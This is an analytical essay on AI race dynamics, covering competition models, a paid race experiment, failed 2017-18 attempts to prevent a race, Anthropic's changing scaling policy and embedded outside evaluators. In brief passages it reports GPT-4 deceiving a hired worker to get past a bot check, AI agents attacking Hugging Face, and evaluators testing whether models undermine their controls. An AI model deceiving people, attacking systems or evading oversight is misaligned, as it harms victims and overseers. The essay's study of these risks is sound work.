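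The models also seem to conflict over secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capability, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden internal models make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The results differ because the players can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only pushes them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so they can use the same information to check that a rival has slowed down. Real companies are more like the second case, which favours openness about progress. But openness can still backfire, because a firm that would quickly learn of its rival stopping is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

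### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 volunteers online to play a race for money and analysed the choices of 338. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company against one competitor and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.

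Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner might lose everything earned in the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

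Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers detected no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although they had predicted before collecting data that the higher maximum would make people more careful. A separate test of the players' appetite for gambling did not predict their choices.

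The competitor's previous choice was the best predictor of whether someone chose Unsafe. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the competitor had chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. The effects of position and habit are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. All these analyses were exploratory,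 meaning that the researchers thought of them after their original predictions had failed.

A larger limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a competitor. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so they could not measure whether people would have been more careful without a rival. They did find that recklessness in one person encouraged it in others, at least among strangers playing for a couple of pounds with two minutes to make each decision.

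#### When a penalty is enough

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. With a 10 percent maximum risk, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the favoured strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the competitor's last move, and at 90 percent it is to start Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the volunteers best when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, so it describes broad tendencies but would predict any one player's choices poorly.

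The payoffs show why a penalty can help, fail or do harm. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the stopping rule.

| What the players do | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against a competitor who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
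| One early Unsafe choice, which the competitor copies once | 59 | 56 | 54 |

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player who always chooses Unsafe can expect to earn very little. But a single Unsafe choice against a trusting competitor still raises expected earnings from 59 to 99, because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. A reward for complete safety would have to be at least 40 units, close to half the prize, to outweigh the gain from that one choice. Small fines and subsidies achieve little when a slight lead is worth so much.

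In the bottom row, the competitor responds. The two players finish level, so cheating early gains no advantage, and the risk of a setback makes it a losing choice at 60 and 90 percent. A moderate penalty can therefore work if rivals notice and respond to unsafe behaviour. At 10 percent, forcing both players to be Safe would slow them down and leave each about 2 units worse off. Penalties therefore do harm when the danger is small and falls only on the players, as it did in the experiment, but an AI disaster would also harm people who never entered the race.

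### When safety sells

Most of these models leave out customers. If an AI agent mistakenly deletes a customer's files, that customer can switch suppliers, but only if there is another one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in safety, and the 2025 paper points out that this spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. For example, getting an assistant to make fewer things up makes it both safer and easier to sell.

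This effect could change the earlier example, in which a company rejects a safety method that would prevent an expected loss of $100 million because the six-week delay would cost $300 million. Suppose competition makes it so easy for customers to leave that an incident would cost $20 billion instead of $5 billion. The method now prevents an expected loss of $400 million and is worth using. But close rivals also make each week of delay more expensive. If the weekly cost triples to $150 million, the delay costs $900 million and the company rejects the method again. Competition helps safety only when it raises the cost of an incident by a larger factor than the cost of delay.

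Competition is most likely to encourage safety when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace to one product. Customers can't easily tell whether a model is hiding its aims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that frontier developers are neglecting the research needed to address catastrophic risks.

Competition can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately first. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, but a firm that waits can learn from what happens to its rival, which is especially useful if the two products are built alike and would fail in the same way. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to release to each waiting for the other to take the risk. When the chance is high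 enough, no firm releases at first, with or without competition.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a product once it proves unsafe. A firm can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or a system that has escaped its control. Their model is therefore most convincing about accidents that markets already handle fairly well.

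They also work out how much liability a company should bear. For a single firm with no rivals, private and public interests match when:

(harm to society − firm's liability) / firm's liability = consumers' gain / firm's profit

If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the firm too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. With two firms, paying for a quarter of the harm is no longer enough, because each still gains by releasing before the other.

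### Evidence from the companies

There is little direct evidence about how competition affects testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of stories about leading developers rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. Neither kind of story shows how much testing the same company would have done without rivals, and launches that weren't rushed rarely make the news.

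The models of competition are more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what companies will do. For example, the best closed AI models are about three months ahead of the best open-weight one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead forces the front-runner to be reckless. In Polborn's model, the danger comes from advantages that decide the contest, and a three-month lead may not do that, which would make it fairly good news. Choosing between the two models would require finding out how many customers a company wins by launching first and how many it keeps once rivals catch up.

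Companies are also less single-minded than the players in these models. Their safety and sales teams want different things, and their staff can resign or talk to journalists. This could make a company more careful than a profit-maximising player, or less consistent. Even so, when the risks are catastrophic, a developer that gains from being first, bears only part of the damage and expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to take more risk than it would without rivals. It is much less certain how strongly real companies respond to that reason.

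A useful field study would record when each model finished training, when testers got access, what problems they found and when the company released the model. Researchers could then compare launches made just before or after a rival's with launches at quieter times. They would have to allow for changes in the tests, because the number of days spent testing could mislead in either direction. A company that uses AI agents to run its evaluations might finish in a week what once took a month, and a more capable model might need a longer examination than its predecessor. A better sign of pressure would be a company cancelling tests it had already planned, or releasing a model before its testers had reported, in the weeks when a competitor was about to launch.

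## Is it cheaper to act before a race begins?

If competition makes developers take more risk, it may be easiest to change their norms and incentives before they compete hard. Several groups tried to do this in 2017 and 2018, when many researchers thought AGI was decades away, and a race followed anyway. Judging those attempts requires estimating how much harder it is to act late and how much anyone could have known at the time.

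### Why late action might cost more

Hendrycks and Mazeika take the early Internet as a warning. Engineers designed many of its first protocols without security in mind, and users still face the resulting security problems. Replacing a protocol is hard because it is useful only while everyone uses the same one. They call this lasting influence of early work a founder effect. They add that building in a safety feature near the end of a project costs more, and that developers sometimes have to launch without the feature because the design no longer allows it.

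Starting early can also help through founder effects. An early benchmark gives researchers a concrete problem to work on, and a safety practice that people have followed for years can become standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika think anomaly detection methods are more mature than they would be if researchers had started on them later.

Habits also become harder to change inside companies. New engineers learn what a normal launch looks like from the people already there. The founders of a firm with 50 employees can change that norm fairly easily. It is harder in a firm with several thousand, where some managers owe their careers to fast launches and investors expect a new model every few months. Staff, contracts and expectations all grow at once, so waiting twice as long may make a change much more than twice as difficult.

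Waiting also means having more developers to persuade. Suppose an agreement needs every developer to join, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is about 51 percent with three developers and about 11 percent with ten. If each developer also wants to check on every other, three developers need 3 such arrangements and ten need 45, so roughly tripling the number of developers multiplies the number of arrangements by fifteen.

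But nobody in 2017 knew which developers would matter. Anthropic and xAI, two of the four American companies now in the lead, did not exist yet, so even a perfect agreement between OpenAI and Google would not have bound them.

### Where the 75 percent figure comes from

In support of early action, Hendrycks and Mazeika also write that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. They cite a 1984 report on system safety in aircraft acquisition, written by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller for the US Department of Defense.

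Other writers give different figures. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, cite the same report for a range of 70 to 80 percent, which they describe as an estimate from the defence community. Their diagram showing that design changes become more expensive as a project goes on uses 80 percent. They adapted it from a 2008 article on digital building models for civil engineers. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, gives 70 to 90 percent without a source.

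None of these works explains how anyone counted the decisions, so the figure is best read as a rough expert estimate about military aircraft. It also measures a share of decisions, not of risk. NASA's decision to launch Challenger came at the end of the process but mattered more than many early ones.

The reasoning behind the figure is more convincing than the figure itself. Leveson explains that engineers who notice a hazard early can often remove it from the design, while those who notice it late have to add protective equipment, which usually costs more and works less well. Fleming and Leveson think safety has a reputation for being expensive largely because people consider it only after the major design decisions, when the only options left are costly backups and oversized safety margins. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether a model will reason in words that people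 can read. They make it before or during training and cannot easily reverse it afterwards.

### Does a culture have an early stage?

An aircraft's design has to be fixed before manufacturing can begin, but an industry's culture has no comparable point at which it becomes fixed. AI companies also start on a new model every few months, so they return to the early stage of design repeatedly. Frola and Miller's estimate is therefore a good reason to involve safety staff at the start of each new model, whether or not a race is on, but it gives little support to the idea that norms must be in place before a race begins.

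Some industries improved safety late. When the US Air Force developed the Atlas missile in the 1950s, nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Investigators traced many early losses to design, operations and management, and the Air Force then made a formal safety programme part of the contract for its next missile, Minuteman. According to *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), safety was not a core concern in early aviation either, and the industry had no procedures for analysing incidents. Global policy decisions over about 20 years made flying much safer while traffic grew enormously.

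But these industries could learn from repeated accidents, and AI developers may not get that chance. Leveson recalls that airlines also had to persuade a sceptical public to fly, which gave them a commercial reason to improve safety. AI companies have found plenty of users without doing anything similar.

Early success can also fade. After a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA built an extensive safety programme under Jerome Lederer. Leveson reports that as years passed without a major new crewed spacecraft, NASA replaced many of the programme's practices with methods from industries with very different needs. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* cites, found that defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. According to *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, accidents often happen because later changes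 break the assumptions behind a design that was originally safe.

Competition is the kind of pressure Rasmussen described. A norm that OpenAI and DeepMind had agreed on in 2017 would have taken little effort to establish, but somebody would have had to keep defending it ever since. Comparisons of early and late action usually leave out that continuing effort.

### Acting before anyone knows what to change

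In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time they can see the problem, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A little algebra shows how the two halves of the dilemma trade off. Say that an early attempt costs 1 unit and has a chance p of solving the problem. Late action costs k units and always works. If the early attempt fails, somebody has to pay for the late action as well:

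Average cost of trying early = 1 + (1 − p)k

Cost of waiting = k

Trying early is cheaper when p is greater than 1/k. The table gives this threshold for some invented cases.

| Situation | Trying early is cheaper if its chance of working is above |
|---|---|
| Late action costs 4 times as much | 25% |
| Late action costs 20 times as much | 5% |
| Late action costs 4 times as much, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone will need it | 50% |
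| Late action costs 4 times as much, and a failed early attempt does damage worth twice its cost | 50% |

The calculation understates the case for early action in one respect, because late action against a dangerous technology may not work at all. Still, it shows why aircraft engineers are right to act early. They know most of the hazards in advance, so p is high, and rebuilding an aircraft is expensive, so k is high too. For AI in 2017, k may have been just as high, but p was surely much lower.

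Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership's record of a workshop held in Tokyo in October 2017 lists the participants' assumptions about AGI alongside the opposite assumptions, and it shows how uncertain the basics were. The group assumed that AGI would take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure. The alternative was that a few key insights would be enough, and that a small group might have them. Tracking chips is a realistic option today only because large projects came to lead AI development, so someone who in 2017 expected a small group to lead would have designed rules for the wrong developers.

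The group's working assumption was that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race might begin in "possibly 15 years", or around 2032, which probably seemed to leave plenty of time.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more, rather than trying to forecast better. Applied to AI, that favours early work on measures that would be useful in many futures, such as protecting employees who report problems or training independent evaluators. Such measures have a higher p because they do not depend on guessing what AGI will look like. Detailed rules for a particular kind of system are much less promising.

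### Was 2023 too early for a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

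Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down now but writes that the idea "made little sense back then". His objection is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, because he doubts that anyone could have used the extra time well. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thinks studying alignment on them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

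Supporters of the letter had given an answer in 2023, though not the one Amodei was looking for. The letter proposed that developers use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and work with policymakers to speed up regulation. In April 2023 the institute published more detailed recommendations, including mandatory outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and national agencies to oversee it. These proposals all address indirect factors, and almost none of them require a model capable of deception.

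Amodei's own plan supports the case for acting earlier. Its first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, and he cites bank supervision as a precedent. Banks had embedded supervisors long before 2023. He also writes that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Lawyers and officials could have started on that problem in 2023 as easily as in 2026.

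Amodei's argument is stronger for technical research, where researchers probably do learn more from a month with a 2026 model than from a month with GPT-4. But they could still learn something from the early models. In a test that OpenAI described when it launched GPT-4, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Amodei had a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter, though that does not make his argument wrong.

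A better objection to the letter is that officials can write audit rules while training continues, and a six-month pause would have given them at most six more months. The harder problem was getting anyone to listen. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the acceleration of AI progress since about the summer of 2026 and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2023 there were fewer people to persuade, but each was harder to persuade because the letter's supporters had nothing similar to point to.

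### Four attempts to prevent a race

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than a hundred researchers and executives to Asilomar, in California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI. The principle on race avoidance is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk spoke at the conference, and both now run leading competitors in the AI race.

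The principle did not define corner cutting or provide a way to check for it. The computer scientist Susan Craw said in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) that the principle would be hard to enforce unless people accepted it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that people would cooperate only if the field first built a shared research culture, and that AI researchers came from too many disciplines to have one. Musk was already saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution did not bind any company.

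**The GoodAI workshops.** GoodAI, a Prague company trying to develop general AI, founded the AI Roadmap Institute, which held a workshop in Prague on 29 May 2017 on how to avoid a race. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) names six participants, four of them from GoodAI. They concentrated on the period before AGI because they thought avoiding a race should be "a preventative, rather than a curative effort". They proposed open safety research and a kind of helpline where any developer could get safety advice anonymously, without revealing what it was working on. They also suggested that rivals start by cooperating where little was at stake, so that trust could grow.

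By the time of the Tokyo workshop in October, Rosa and colleagues wrote, they wanted to guide or manage a race rather than avoid one. The workshop's 14 participants, who came mostly from universities, small companies and research centres, discussed whether a race might be a useful stimulus. None represented OpenAI or DeepMind. GoodAI then opened a public competition for ideas in 2018, with prizes from a $5 million fund that also had to cover its other challenges. It planned to have industry leaders judge the ten best entries, which would have introduced them to the ideas without giving them a reason to adopt them.

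The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, held a strategy meeting in 2018 on coordination between companies and great powers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, lists 51 participants, six of whom worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain. Nobody on the list worked for a government or a Chinese developer.

The meeting's recommendations were sensible and mostly general. Rivals should cooperate early on concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents. Companies should signal cooperation through public statements, joint research and leading by example. Experts and decision-makers should form a lasting community that could coordinate quickly in an emergency. Duettmann and colleagues also called for research on whether a race in capabilities could become a race in security and control.

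Some participants later gained influence. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Tom Brown, then at Google Brain, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had also been in Tokyo, led Anthropic's first major investment round. Its founders hoped to raise standards across the industry, but they also added a competitor to it.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

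In theory this was the best designed of the four. A developer that expects to join the winner loses less by coming second, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues makes both teams more careful. The clause also came from a company that was in the race. But OpenAI alone decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and no rival can hold it to the promise. Anthropic now has the most capable public model, and many people would regard it as the kind of project the clause describes, but OpenAI is still competing with it.

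### What the failures show

One reading is that prevention was futile. The best evidence is the OpenAI clause, since a leading developer made a written promise and kept competing anyway. The Asilomar conference also supports this reading, because the people who could have honoured its principle attended.

The other efforts were so small that their failure is only weak evidence that a race was impossible to prevent. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that prevention was impossible, and that if it was possible, an attempt by a few dozen people had a 5 percent chance of success. After one such attempt fails, this person should raise the probability that prevention was impossible to only about 51 percent, because failure was likely either way. Four independent failures would raise it to about 55 percent. The failure of a single well-funded attempt with a 60 percent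 chance of success would raise it from 50 percent to 71 percent.

They may also have come too late. In a 2016 article that Afanasjeva and colleagues cite, Edward Geist argued that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that people should manage it instead. If Geist was right, a campaign to prevent the race would have had to start before deep learning had attracted much money, when hardly anyone would have seen the need for it. Collingridge's dilemma may mean that for some technologies there is no good time to act.

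The most useful early action would have been to get the three or four leading laboratories of 2017 to accept a specific rule with outside checks, but nobody seems to have tried this. Newcomers could have ignored the rule, but they would have hired many of their staff from those laboratories, and those people would have brought their habits with them.

### Ideas ready for a crisis

Early work that fails to prevent a race can still be useful later. Hendrycks and Mazeika support this with Milton Friedman's remark about crises, that the job of people with unpopular proposals is to keep them available until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". One of their examples is anomaly detection, which legislators can write into regulation when a crisis comes if researchers have made it simple and reliable enough.

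The summer of 2026 tested this idea. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, company heads who had ignored or rejected earlier calls for restraint came out in favour of pacing. They did need ideas quickly, but the ones they chose are hard to trace to the meetings of 2017 and 2018. Amodei, for instance, took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking. His proposal was practical because METR already had staff who knew how to examine a frontier model, and in a crisis an organisation that can start work immediately is more useful than a list of recommendations.

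The meetings probably had more influence through the people who attended them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in both GoodAI workshops. Eight years later he was still writing about how to avoid a race, and he had much better evidence about China. A funder who wants ideas to be ready for the next crisis should probably give careers and organisations priority over conferences.

Friedman's remark applies to bad ideas as well. Plans for winning the race or sabotaging a rival's data centres also exist, and a frightened government might adopt those first. Early work on restraint therefore has to be at least as detailed as those plans. It helps if an official can see what a proposal would cost and who would carry it out.

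Companies are already racing, but governments may not be. Most researchers who have looked at China's policies conclude that Beijing is not yet racing to AGI. Only two governments would need to agree at first, and a race between them would be extremely hard to stop once their armed forces depended on it. People also know far more than they did in 2017 about what they would have to control, so they are more likely to choose the right measure now, while waiting could still make a race much harder to stop.

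## Can one company's example change the norms of its rivals?

Anthropic's leaders think a company can improve the industry's norms while competing at the frontier, by setting safety practices that rivals feel pressure to copy. They call this strategy the "race to the top". If it works, norms can change during the race without a treaty or a law.

### How the pressure is supposed to work

Anthropic's strategy is to adopt a safety practice and show that a company can follow it and still do well. Recruits, and sometimes customers or the press, then reward the practice, and rivals match it to avoid losing out. Anthropic also publishes its technical methods so that other companies can use them. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

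Amodei describes recruitment in more detail than any other channel of influence. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because they knew it for some responsible practice. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

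This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures and names no specific practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

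Competition for engineers should spread cheap safety practices much more effectively than expensive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival loses 20 engineers a year because it lacks a practice another company has, and that it values each engineer at $5 million. It would then pay up to $100 million a year to match the practice. Publishing a safety policy costs far less than that, but a 13-week pause in development, at $50 million a week, would cost $650 million, and the rival would rather lose the engineers. Recruits also judge a company from outside, so a rival may be able to win them back with a weaker practice that has the same name.

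### Safety policies spread, and then loosened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to having stricter safeguards in place if a model reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

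Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's record in February. The company had hoped that others would introduce similar policies, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after. Anthropic adds that some companies built filters like its own against bioweapons requests, and that the policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

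The timing is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but governments were also pressing them. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Anthropic's example probably influenced what the policies contained more than whether companies wrote them.

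The commitments then became more conditional. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check first that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. These clauses allowed the companies to weaken safeguards later but did not weaken any at the time.

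Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ widely from its own plans at the highest threshold, where AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that outsiders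 review. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

Anthropic says it weakened the commitment in large part because rivals had not matched it. The policy describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

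Anthropic had other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

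The timing is harder to defend. According to the policy, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment because it expected competition to make it a disadvantage, before competition had done so. This counts against the idea that a company can keep to a norm that puts it at a disadvantage until its rivals adopt it.

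Rivals can copy a company's retreat from a safety commitment as easily as they can copy the commitment itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for honesty, since admitting that it would not keep a promise is better than quietly breaking it just before a launch. But Mowshowitz also describes outsiders who now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless and ask why anyone else should commit if Anthropic can't.

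Anthropic revised the policy four times in the first 29 months after publishing it and four more times in the next five months. Even if most of the changes were small, few recruits or journalists could also keep up with the text well enough to tell whether a competitor had matched it.

Anthropic still promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These promises could matter a lot if the companies are in a game of trust rather than a true prisoner's dilemma, but they depend on someone being able to see what rivals do in private.

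### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing, could provide that view from inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The trouble that led to the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator working inside the company might notice these things.

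In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access without waiting for anyone else. The team would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says Anthropic's version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish.

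Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team and says that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

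This was an improvement on the old terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Under the new terms, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its November assessment. Anthropic said its heavy redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly commercial, but publishing a faster way to build AI would also speed up the race. METR could at least tell readers which important evidence was missing.

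OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable to" employee-like access.

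| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
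| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the other two arrangements. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

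Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees "tell you what you're missing", she said. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

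OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce's terms partly support this, because Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 and its full, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose good partners, but he concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

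Anthropic's example probably made OpenAI promise more than it otherwise would have. Altman's promise was an explicit response to Amodei's, which is very clear evidence of imitation. But OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack before Amodei's essay appeared, and the accord gave it another reason to act. OpenAI delivered noticeably less than it had promised, as one would expect if recruits and reporters know more about the announcement than about the contract.

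### A shelved model and three dismissals

Outside evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 gave its staff mixed evidence about whether they should be afraid.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, its managers acted on bad news from their own researchers. Managers in the culture of denial that Leveson describes ignore such news. It is hard to give Anthropic's example much credit for the decision, though, because OpenAI had its own release standards and commercial and political reasons to wait.

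Eleven days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

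Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

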